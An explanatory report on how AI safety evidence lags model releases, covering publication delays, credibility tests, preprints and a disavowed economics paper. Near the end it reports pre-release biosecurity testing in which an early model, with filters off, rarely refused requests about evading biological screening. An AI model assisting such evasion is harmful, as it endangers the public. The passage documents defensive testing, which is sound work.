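# Producing credible AI safety evidence in time for decisions

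## Why evidence about AI arrives late and what makes it credible

AI safety evidence consists of findings about how AI systems harm people, or could, and how well measures against that harm work. It comes from laboratory tests, experiments with volunteers, accident records and reports from ordinary users. Legislators rely on it to write rules, hospitals to decide whether to offer patients a chatbot, and AI developers to decide whether to release a new model. Much of this research concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

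A careful AI safety study can take a year or more to design, run and publish, while developers replace their models within months. Faster methods exist, but most of them leave out some of the checks that make a finding credible.

### One study and the models it tested

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and where to go for help. Their study went through the usual stages. Once researchers have a question, they look for funding, and publication can come years after they get it. *Publication speed in pharmacy practice journals* cites a median of 25 months from funding to publication for the published trials of one US funder, and 7.1 years for trials with Australian public funding.

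An ethics committee approved the protocol. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The team ran three small pilots to improve the instructions. It also preregistered the study by publicly recording its questions, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. It then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK.

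One of the three models the researchers tested was GPT-4o, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in May 2024, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche*. While the researchers analysed, wrote and waited, OpenAI launched GPT-5, withdrew GPT-4o and then brought it back for paying users after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI then released two later models in the same product line, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

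| Date | The study | Models in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | GPT-4o appears |
| 21 August to 14 October 2024 | Participants complete the scenarios | |
| April 2025 | Authors post a first version online | |
| 4 May 2025 | *Nature Medicine* receives the manuscript | |
| August 2025 | Manuscript under review | GPT-5 appears; GPT-4o goes, then returns for paying users |
| 22 October 2025 | Journal accepts the paper | |
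| November 2025 | | OpenAI gives GPT-5 three months' notice |
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 appears |
| 9 February 2026 | Journal publishes the paper | |
| 13 February 2026 | | GPT-4o and GPT-5 leave ChatGPT |
| 11 March 2026 | | GPT-5.1 leaves ChatGPT |

Bean and colleagues' article was published almost eighteen months after the first participant took part, although the work with participants took only eight weeks. According to the dates in the article, about 29 weeks passed between the last participant and submission, 24 between submission and acceptance, and 16 more before publication. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for about six months in total, roughly as long as the manuscript was under review. GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT four days after the study was published. OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though it remained available to companies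 that build OpenAI's models into their own products.

This was fast by the standards of medicine. *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* found that trial data had a median age of 33.9 months at publication, counted from the midpoint of data collection. Counted the same way, the chatbot data were about 17 months old. But a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while AI models are replaced faster each year. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 8 flagship releases from seven leading developers in 2023 and 24 in 2025. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) found that most of the delay builds up before submission, so speeding up the journals would help only partly.

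The most common quicker alternative to a study with people is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers. MedQA, for example, consists of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues ran the models on the 236 MedQA questions that matched their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people, and the scenarios in which they did well were different from those in which people did well. The study covered only three models and ten scenarios, but on this evidence neither benchmarks nor simulated patients can replace a study with people.

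### The evidence dilemma

Governments often have to act before such studies are finished, even though acting without them is risky. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this the evidence dilemma. According to the report, AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early, on little evidence, may introduce ineffective or harmful measures that may be hard to remove later. Those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed to risks in the meantime.

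Slow research is only one reason evidence about AI arrives late. Bengio and colleagues also point to gaps in basic understanding, since developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. They add that outsiders lack information, such as what the training data contained and what safety problems came up during development. Tests before release are also poor predictors of how a model behaves in real use, a problem they call the evaluation gap. Even without these problems, major laws take years to pass.

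Developers face the same dilemma. In 2025 several of them had no proof that their models were dangerous, but released them with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That decision was probably easier than most, because a company can usually loosen a safeguard faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue in a *Science* paper, summarised by the University of Cambridge, that technology companies use the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation while withholding what researchers need to produce it. They want, among other things, to require less evidence before starting to test remedies.

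### Five tests of credibility

Early evidence eases the dilemma only if it is credible. *A Unified Framework to Quantify the Credibility of Scientific Findings* defines a credible finding as one that has repeatedly survived risky attempts to prove it false. Very little research on a six-month-old model could meet that standard, because hardly anyone has had time to repeat it. Nosek, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific findings*, offer criteria that are easier to apply to new work. They ask whether research is accountable, open to evaluation and well formulated, whether others have evaluated it, whether it controls for bias and reduces error, and whether the evidence warrants the claims. The Center for Open Science, where Nosek works, says the framework applies to all kinds of research. For studies of AI models, five tests cover most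 of these criteria.

Readers must be able to identify the system that was tested. They need the exact model version and the test configuration, which is everything else that affects a result, such as prompts, settings, tools and route of access. Bean and colleagues give these details, but many researchers leave them out. Gabashvili examined 761 records from a systematic review (a study that searches the literature by a stated method and assesses every paper that meets its criteria) of language models in clinical medicine. In 210 of those records, the model was identified only as "ChatGPT", with no version. ChatGPT has run on many models, so readers can't tell which one those results describe.

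Credible evidence also needs a fair comparison. In the medical study, chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models alone did so in 94.9%. For a health service, it is more useful to compare chatbot users with people who had no chatbot and used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. That group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the two groups did not differ significantly on where to seek help. The study therefore found no uplift, which is the term researchers use for the improvement AI brings compared with a group without it.

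The comparison is fair because the trial randomly assigned participants to receive a chatbot or not, so the groups should have been alike at the start. They could still have come to differ through selection bias, the error that arises when the people, tasks or results that researchers observe differ systematically from those they miss. If the most frustrated chatbot users had given up halfway, for instance, the remaining users would have made the chatbots look better than they were. Bean and colleagues checked for this and found that 101 participants dropped out after reaching the experiment, in similar numbers from each group.

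For evidence to be credible, researchers must not be able to choose their results after the fact. When no effect exists, a statistical test using the usual threshold still gives a false positive one time in twenty. A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, with no real effect on any of them, therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false positive to report. Preregistration lets readers see when a team changes its plan, though it does not prevent the change. Bean and colleagues changed their rule for ending data collection after a technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants, and they added the tests of the models alone after preregistering. They disclose both changes, and neither looks like an attempt to rescue a result. Anyone who looks at the published evidence early will also see too many positive results, because negative results take longer to appear. *Extent of Non-Publication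 in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* describes one group of studies in which positive results took a median of 25 months to reach a journal and negative results took 38.5 months.

Outsiders must be able to check the work. A familiar form of checking is peer review, in which other specialists criticise a manuscript before a journal accepts it. The medical study was peer reviewed between May and October 2025. Peer review does not guarantee an article free of errors. The first published version had a graph whose axis ran 0, 20, 80, 60, 80, 100, as Bean and colleagues' *Publisher Correction* records. That error was harmless and easy to see. To look for serious errors, outsiders need the prompts, the data, the scoring method and preferably the model itself, which may no longer be available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks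 of retiring Claude models.

Finally, a conclusion must be no stronger than the data support. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, five AI systems each answered 26 questions about hip replacement. The versions of ChatGPT made no major errors, but the authors rightly decline to call any system safe. Their study had low statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A model that makes major errors at random in one answer out of fifty would answer all 26 questions without one about 59% of the time. Even with an error rate of one in ten, it would do so about 6% of the time.

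Bean and colleagues are also careful to limit their conclusion to the models they tested, except in one sentence, where they write that giving people "current generations of LLMs" does not appear to improve their understanding of medical information. This was reasonable in early 2025, but by the day of publication the current generation included GPT-5.2, which none of the participants had used. Claim currency is the extent to which a conclusion still holds after the models or products have changed, and a conclusion can lose it even when its authors made no mistake.

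### Five channels

Five alternatives to the ordinary route each change a different part of the timeline.

- A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before journal peer review. It removes the wait for review and production: Bean and colleagues posted theirs in April 2025, some ten months before the journal version.
- A registered report is a paper whose plan passes peer review, and wins acceptance from a journal, before anyone knows the results. It moves the main round of review from the end of the timeline to a point before data collection.
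- A rapid-cycle trial is a short randomized trial that an organisation builds into its normal operations, and its result decides which version to test next. It shortens recruitment and data collection, because the participants are already using the service.
- A living systematic review is a systematic review that its authors search and update on a stated schedule as new studies appear. It shortens the last stretch, between the publication of single studies and an up-to-date account of what they add up to.
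- A practitioner report is a first-hand observation of AI behaviour that someone who uses or tests AI at work posts publicly. It skips funding, ethics approval and formal review, and leaves the checking to its readers.

Unlike the others on the list, the registered report is included mainly because it adds credibility. Researchers cannot begin collecting data until reviewers have approved their plan, and new models may appear while they wait. In return, the journal commits to publishing whatever they find, including unwelcome results.

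## How old the tested models are when studies appear

When *Nature Medicine* published the medical chatbot trial in February 2026, GPT-4o was almost 21 months old. Model age is the time between a model's release and the appearance of a study that tests it. In 2026, several researchers measured model age across large collections of papers. By their figures, the trial's model age was higher than most but well within the normal range.

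### Model age in days

Gabashvili collected 1,845 publications, dated from 2023 to late November 2026, in which researchers compared language models with each other, with people or with a fixed standard. A preprint and its later journal version counted as two publications because they appeared on different dates. If a paper covered several models, Gabashvili used the release date of the newest one, so a paper on five old models and one recent model counted as recent. Even so, the median model age at publication was 474 days, or 15.6 months. The middle half of the publications fell between 284 and 721 days.

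| Year | All publications (median days) | Journal articles (median days) | Preprints (median days) | Appeared after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 261 | 142 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 504 | 226 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 564 | 307 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 | 569 | 228 | 97.0% |

The median age of tested models fell slightly in 2026, but the share of papers that appeared after the release of a successor (a later model from the same developer and product line) kept rising. Developers now release models more often, so a delay of the same length spans more releases. The slowest papers also became slower. A tenth of papers published in 2025 tested models that were at least 996 days old, and in 2026 that threshold rose to 1,295 days, about three and a half years.

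Part of the rise since 2023 comes from the way the collection was built. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so a chatbot study from 2023 could hardly have tested an old model. Gabashvili also found 177 of the 190 publications from 2023 in existing systematic reviews, but nearly all of the 732 from 2026 through new searches. The 2026 figures are therefore a better guide to current practice than the trend. They still don't come from a random sample, and more than three quarters of the whole collection concerns health.

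Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), whose results Gabashvili cites, did a larger count for medicine, covering 5,343 papers that named a specific generative AI model. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and for 94% of the papers a newer release was already available. Among the 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's collection, the median was also 14.2 months. The two collections probably share some papers, but the researchers selected them by different rules, so the matching medians lend the figure some support.

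*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers far fewer papers in more detail. Iacono selected 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, aiming for a wide range of tasks and publication routes. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. One person chose and coded the studies, with an AI model helping to find them, so we can't infer from these numbers what is typical of the field. All 40 studies included an OpenAI system, which may partly reflect how Iacono searched.

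One journal published an article three days after accepting it, and the newest model tested in it was already about 287 days old. The models tested in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old, so a recent date on a preprint does not guarantee recent evidence. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested models already had a successor, but researchers had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor in only three.

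### Distance from the best available model

A model's age in days is only a rough measure of how outdated it is, because a year-old model can still be among the best and a month-old one can be weak. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the tested models trailed the frontier in capability. They searched a database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used an AI model to sort the 112,303 results. It identified 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education.

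They scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper they calculated:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so a team that tested the first when the second was the best model available would have a gap of 7.9 points. Gringras and Salahshoor had enough information to calculate the gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. After allowing for differences between fields, they found that the gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

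This gap is measured on the day of the test, so it excludes publication delay. The typical team was already behind the most capable publicly available models when it started collecting results.

How far the tested models lag behind the best available is less certain, because most authors do not say when they ran their tests. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If they assume no delay, the median gap rises to 14.84 points, because the best available model on the later date is stronger. If they assume a full year, it falls to 3.83. For the 746 papers with a stated test date and a scored model, the median was 3.52, about a third of the headline figure of 10.45. Those papers are not typical, since authors in medicine, for instance, state the date much more often than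 authors in programming. But 3.52 is the only one of these figures that does not depend on assumed test dates, so it should be quoted alongside 10.45.

The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. A gap appeared in every field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, and under every assumption about test dates. About 17% of the papers included the best model available at the time, but 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and had a median gap of 29.35 points. Some of these papers specified only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap for all papers fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

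Their keyword search also missed papers. They estimate that it caught about 60% of the relevant work in the two subject areas they checked. The papers it missed seemed to be at least as far behind as those it caught, so including them would probably not close the gap.

### Where the delay builds up

Gabashvili divides a model's age at publication into two parts:

age at publication = age when the journal receives the manuscript + time from receipt to publication

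Of the 1,622 journal articles, 545 had usable dates for both the tested model's age when the journal received the paper and the time from receipt to publication. The median age at receipt was 299 days, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days.

Suppose a model comes out on 1 January 2026 and a study of it takes the median time at each stage. The journal receives the manuscript on 27 October 2026 and publishes it on 13 March 2027, 436 days after the model's release. The journal accounts for 137 of those days, or 31%. Even if it could review, edit and publish the paper instantly, the model would be 299 days old when the study appeared.

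This is only an illustration, because the medians of two stages need not add up to the median total. If three papers took 100, 200 and 300 days to reach a journal and then spent 300, 50 and 100 days there, the two medians would be 200 and 100, but the median total would be 400. Gabashvili's other figures also suggest, though, that more of the delay comes before the journal receives an article than after. In 77% of the 545 articles, the time before receipt was the longer part. Of the articles that appeared after a successor model's release, 80.6% were already behind a successor when the journal received them. Between the quarter of articles with the oldest models and the quarter with the youngest, 84% of the difference in average age had built up before receipt.

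Some journals take much longer than the average. In the medical chatbot trial, GPT-4o was about a year old when *Nature Medicine* received the manuscript, and another nine months passed before publication. Instant review would have cut the model's age at publication by more than two fifths.

The 31% probably also understates the time peer review takes. If one journal rejects a paper after four months and the authors send it to another, those four months count as time before receipt at the second journal. Gabashvili's dates don't distinguish those months from the time researchers spent choosing a model, getting approval, collecting data and writing.

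Gabashvili found little sign that more demanding studies tested older models. When a journal received the manuscript or the preprint went online, models in complex studies had a median age of 275 days, compared with 265.5 in basic ones. Models were older in studies with human assessors than in automated ones, at 314.5 days against 261, but the difference could easily be chance. Who had done the assessing was clear in only 40% of cases, so the comparison could have missed an effect of human assessment.

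When preprints went online, the newest model they tested was a median of 218 days old, 81 days younger than in manuscripts when journals received them. After adjusting for year and how each paper was found, Gabashvili estimates an average difference of 109 days, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis with more adjustments. Skipping peer review cannot explain the difference, because model age for journal articles is measured here before review begins. However, the two groups consist of different papers, and people who post preprints may work faster or prefer newer models.

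Perhaps researchers are choosing models that are already old when their studies begin. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, argue that this is the main reason the most rigorous studies are so far behind. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 11,628 records on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. About half named a model family, such as GPT-4 or Claude, in the title or abstract. For these, the average time from the newest named model's release to the study's publication rose from about four months to eighteen. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023.

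In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' collection, the median randomized trial tested a model that was 21 months old when the trial appeared, and the median preprint tested one that was three months old. But 62% of the trials had tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other kinds of study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the models researchers choose, which they could change, and much less from how long careful work takes.

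Bin Tareaf and colleagues cannot really tell from their method whether the delay comes from slow trials or from teams choosing old models. If a model family is still in development, they date it by its newest release when the trial is published. A trial that used an early GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared two years later therefore counts as a test of the newest GPT-4 at that point, so the delay looks short however long the trial took. Their comparison of old and current families has a similar problem. A team might choose a current model, spend two years on a trial and publish after the developer has moved on to another family. The team would then seem to have chosen an old model. Only 22 trials tested a family still in development, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that the time trials take may also contribute to the delay.

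Gringras and Salahshoor, who compare models as of the date of testing, provide better evidence for the role of choice. In 4,014 of the papers they studied, researchers tested a model even though a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already out. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. Journal delays cannot explain this, though cost or limited access might.

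Faster journals would help, but a team could often save more time by starting with a newer model. Planning to replace the model during the study, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest, would also help.

### Which conclusions age fastest

A new model does not affect all of a paper's conclusions equally, so Iacono argues for judging separately whether each claim is still current. In his example, it will always be true that GPT-4o achieved 68% on a test when researchers queried it in September 2024, but reporting the same result as "large language models achieve 68%" may be false within months.

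He sorts claims into four types:

| Type of claim | Examples | How fast it ages | What to check when models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy scores, league tables, "AI cannot do this" | Fast, sometimes with a single successor | A few cases that could change the conclusion |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, use of tools, speed, cost | Fast, even if only the product around the model changes | The full setup, after any important change |
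| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of mistake, effects of prompts | Varies; a pattern may outlast the score | Typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, workflow | Often slowly | Whether the effect depends on what the model can do |

A deployed system here means a model that people outside its developer already use, together with the product around it. Iacono's scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether claims go out of date at these speeds. Trust, for example, could change quickly if a new model made far fewer mistakes or a much more visible mistake.

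Still, the scheme makes the medical chatbot trial easier to interpret. How often participants named a relevant condition is a capability result, which a better model could change. The finding that a model's exam scores did not predict how well people did with its help is closer to a mechanism. It may last longer, but someone would have to check it on newer models.

Claims about what AI cannot do are especially easy to refute, because one successful test of one model is enough. A demonstration that AI can do something usually stays relevant as models improve. Iacono reports that OpenAI's published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, were 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. The test conditions differed, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the newer model. The two models appeared about fifteen months apart, which is close to the median model age in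 Gabashvili's collection. A conclusion that AI fails at most of these problems would have become false in that time.

Authors often make the kind of claim that goes out of date fastest without saying which model it rests on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the tested models. They used an AI model to classify the abstracts and corrected the estimate for the model's errors using 231 abstracts that two people had also coded. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication, but this trend is not corrected for those errors.

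In their invented but realistic example, a team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without web search or other tools. The team writes in its abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the headline cannot know that the result concerns one small model tested without most of its possible aids.

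### Newer models do not always do better

Today's models sometimes do far better than the models a study tested. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that test reasoning, launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 63%, according to a measurement by the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). At the typical pace, a paper on the models of March 2026 would appear around the middle of 2027, more than half a year after its main finding had stopped being true of the best models.

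A result can go out of date even when the model stays the same, because the test setup can also change the score. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the standard setup but 99% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps.

Newer models have shown no such progress on a test of research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed and whose scorers said they were confident. The authors estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

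The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol came out a month later and was among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but it and Claude Opus 5 both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November on three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

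These results show that models can improve greatly at other tasks without any visible gain at judging research. They do not prove that models are getting worse at it. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

Assuming that safeguards improve steadily from one model to the next could be dangerous. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and ran some of the tests with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off. Without the filters, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, though earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full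 set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have compensated for the weakness. But anyone relying on the tests of GPT-6 Astra would have wrongly believed that the early version refused these requests without the filters.

SecureBio gained access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report less than three weeks later, four days before the model's public release. It published a summary about two weeks after the release. Outside researchers without early access cannot match this timing, but it shows that tested models need not be hundreds of days old when results appear.

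Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference in the capability gap. Readers therefore have no good reason to discount only the negative findings in older studies.

### Are journal studies obsolete on arrival?

The physician Vinay Prasad thinks academic medicine is too slow to study AI products. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad (2026) attacks a comparison of medical AI tools that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The tools were last tested in February, so the results were at least four months old when the paper appeared. Prasad calls the paper "already obsolete" and the result "useless by the time it appears," and he blames the whole process of writing, submitting, reviewing and typesetting.

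He has a point about the ranking. A single release can change which chatbot comes first, so a hospital choosing a product in June should not rely on a ranking from February. But four months from the last test to publication is quick for a journal. If even that is too slow, journals are the wrong place to publish rankings unless someone keeps them up to date.

A dated result can still be useful. Iacono argues that it remains evidence about the system researchers tested, though it applies to a narrower range of other systems. People may also still be using the tested system. For example, the medical chatbot trial was still current for a clinic whose software ran on GPT-4o after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

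Old results also give later researchers a baseline. Without the earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio could not have known that the model's successor refused less often. Gabashvili warns against treating a model's newness as a mark of quality, because this would discourage researchers from repeating earlier work or deliberately studying older models.

Prasad also argues that accuracy will matter least in deciding which medical AI doctors use, and that speed and access to patients' records will matter more. This fits badly with his claim that such research is useless. If he is right about what matters, the comparison in *Nature Medicine* measured the wrong thing, however quickly it was published. Researchers would do better to study how these tools fit into a doctor's work, and on Iacono's scheme those findings should last longer than a ranking.

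## Preprints and laboratory reports

Researchers who find journals too slow can post a preprint, which reaches readers within days because almost nobody checks it first. Preprints also tend to cover newer models than journal articles do. AI developers are even faster, and often publish a report on a new model the day they release it. Most checking of preprints and developer reports happens after people have started using the results, if it happens at all.

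### From upload to correction

Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, a server that receives roughly 24,000 submissions a month across physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields, according to Physics Today. Volunteer moderators check whether each paper is in the right category and looks like genuine scholarship. arXiv tells volunteers that a typical day may involve ten papers and take about ten minutes. If a moderator does nothing, the paper goes online. Moderators can reject obviously plagiarised or fabricated work, but a minute per paper is too short to tell whether a plausible table of results is real.

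Each posted paper has a permanent identifier and a version number. Authors can replace the text at any time, but earlier versions stay public, as arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability* explains, so readers can see exactly what changed. However, arXiv leaves revisions after the fifth version out of its daily emails, according to *To replace an article*, so a subscriber could miss a late correction.

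arXiv has no comment section, so critics write on blogs, forums and social media, where the paper's readers may never see them. Many authors also submit the paper to a journal or conference, and may revise the preprint when reviewers find mistakes.

If a paper turns out to be badly wrong, its author can withdraw it but can't delete it, and copies that people have already downloaded won't show that it was withdrawn. arXiv adds a new version that gives the reason and has no full text, and it keeps the old versions available under a warning banner, according to *Withdrawing an article*. bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, also stamp "Withdrawn" across the earlier PDFs. Since August 2023 they have added the word to the title that search engines and indexes receive, according to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

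By September 2024, arXiv had recorded just over 14,000 withdrawals in its history, about half a percent of its papers. This rate is a poor measure of how many papers are wrong, because an author normally has to request a withdrawal.

In 2025, arXiv stopped considering computer science review articles, which summarise other research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless submitters show that a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. According to The Decoder, arXiv said that a flood of such papers, many written with AI, was overwhelming its volunteers. Reports of new experiments can still go online without peer review. But a team that summarises the evidence on a safety question, or proposes a policy, has lost most of arXiv's speed advantage.

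In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text they have not checked. The ban requires indisputable evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers, according to 404 Media. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that many authors will remain restricted after the suspension until they have submitted work that has already passed peer review, typically three such submissions. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The ban should catch careless authors but not careful fabricators, who leave no such evidence.

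### What journal review changed during COVID-19

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) measured how much journal review changes preprints by comparing bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints with the versions that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract had changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes did not alter the overall message.

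This is reassuring only about the preprints that journals accepted. Those that journals rejected or authors abandoned probably include the worst. The COVID-19 papers were also published within four months of posting, so the journals had little time to ask for new experiments. Even when a preprint and its published version agree, both may contain the same mistake.

Peer reviewers missed a serious failure in May 2020, when *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The reviewers had seen the manuscript but not the underlying records. Outside researchers soon noticed oddities in the data, such as more deaths in Australian hospitals than the country had officially recorded. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, refused to show the records to independent auditors, and three of the four authors retracted the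 paper thirteen days after publication.

Journals have also published unreliable research on AI. A study of ChatGPT in education, published in May 2025, received 504 citations before its retraction in April 2026, according to *Integrity Breach* on the blog flyingpenguin.

### The materials-discovery preprint

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that seemed to offer rare evidence of how AI affects scientific work. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a trial in which a large US company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists almost doubled their output, the bottom third gained little, and 82% of all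 the scientists reported less satisfaction with their work.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, a leading labour economist, both praised the paper. Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, later reconstructed for *The Wall Street Journal* how it spread and fell apart. With the dates of the official documents that relied on the paper, their account gives this sequence:

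| Date | How the paper spread | How doubts grew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Toner-Rodgers presents it at the National Bureau of Economic Research; a witness cites it in testimony to Congress | |
| December 2024 | *Nature* highlights it; it goes onto arXiv; *The Wall Street Journal* profiles its author | |
| 5 January 2025 | | A computer scientist, Charles Elkan, emails Acemoglu and Autor |
| 31 January | | The glass maker Corning files a complaint over a web address |
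| February | | Acemoglu and Autor take the case to MIT's disciplinary committee |
| 5 March | Toner-Rodgers presents it at a materials science workshop | |
| 27 March | Congress's research service summarises it | |
| 1 April | The president of the European Central Bank relies on it in a speech | |
| 16 May | | MIT disavows it |

The last three entries in the middle column came after the two professors had taken their concerns to MIT. The Congressional Research Service (2025) presented the trial to lawmakers as a case study of how AI changes work. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) cited it among newer studies in which the strongest performers gained most, then warned of greater inequality in the labour market. Neither could have learned of the investigation from the paper's arXiv page. MIT issued its public statement 131 days after Elkan's email.

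Elkan, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning. He wondered why a company would keep quiet about such a valuable tool, and how the tool could have worked so well so early. Another sceptic, writing for the Good Science Project, had publicly questioned the paper months before MIT disavowed it. After reading the whole paper, including the appendices, he asked whether a first-year student could have classified 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand in several unfamiliar fields.

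Corning's complaint concerned the web address corningresearch.com. The United Nations agency that decided the case said Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or supplied data. The reporters also found that an early draft had 421 research teams and a later one had 221.

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy law. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that, after the company tried to pull out, he had faked only the agreement to use them.

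MIT understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and it told Toner-Rodgers to make that request. When he did not, MIT wrote to arXiv itself. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because the paper was influencing debate about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

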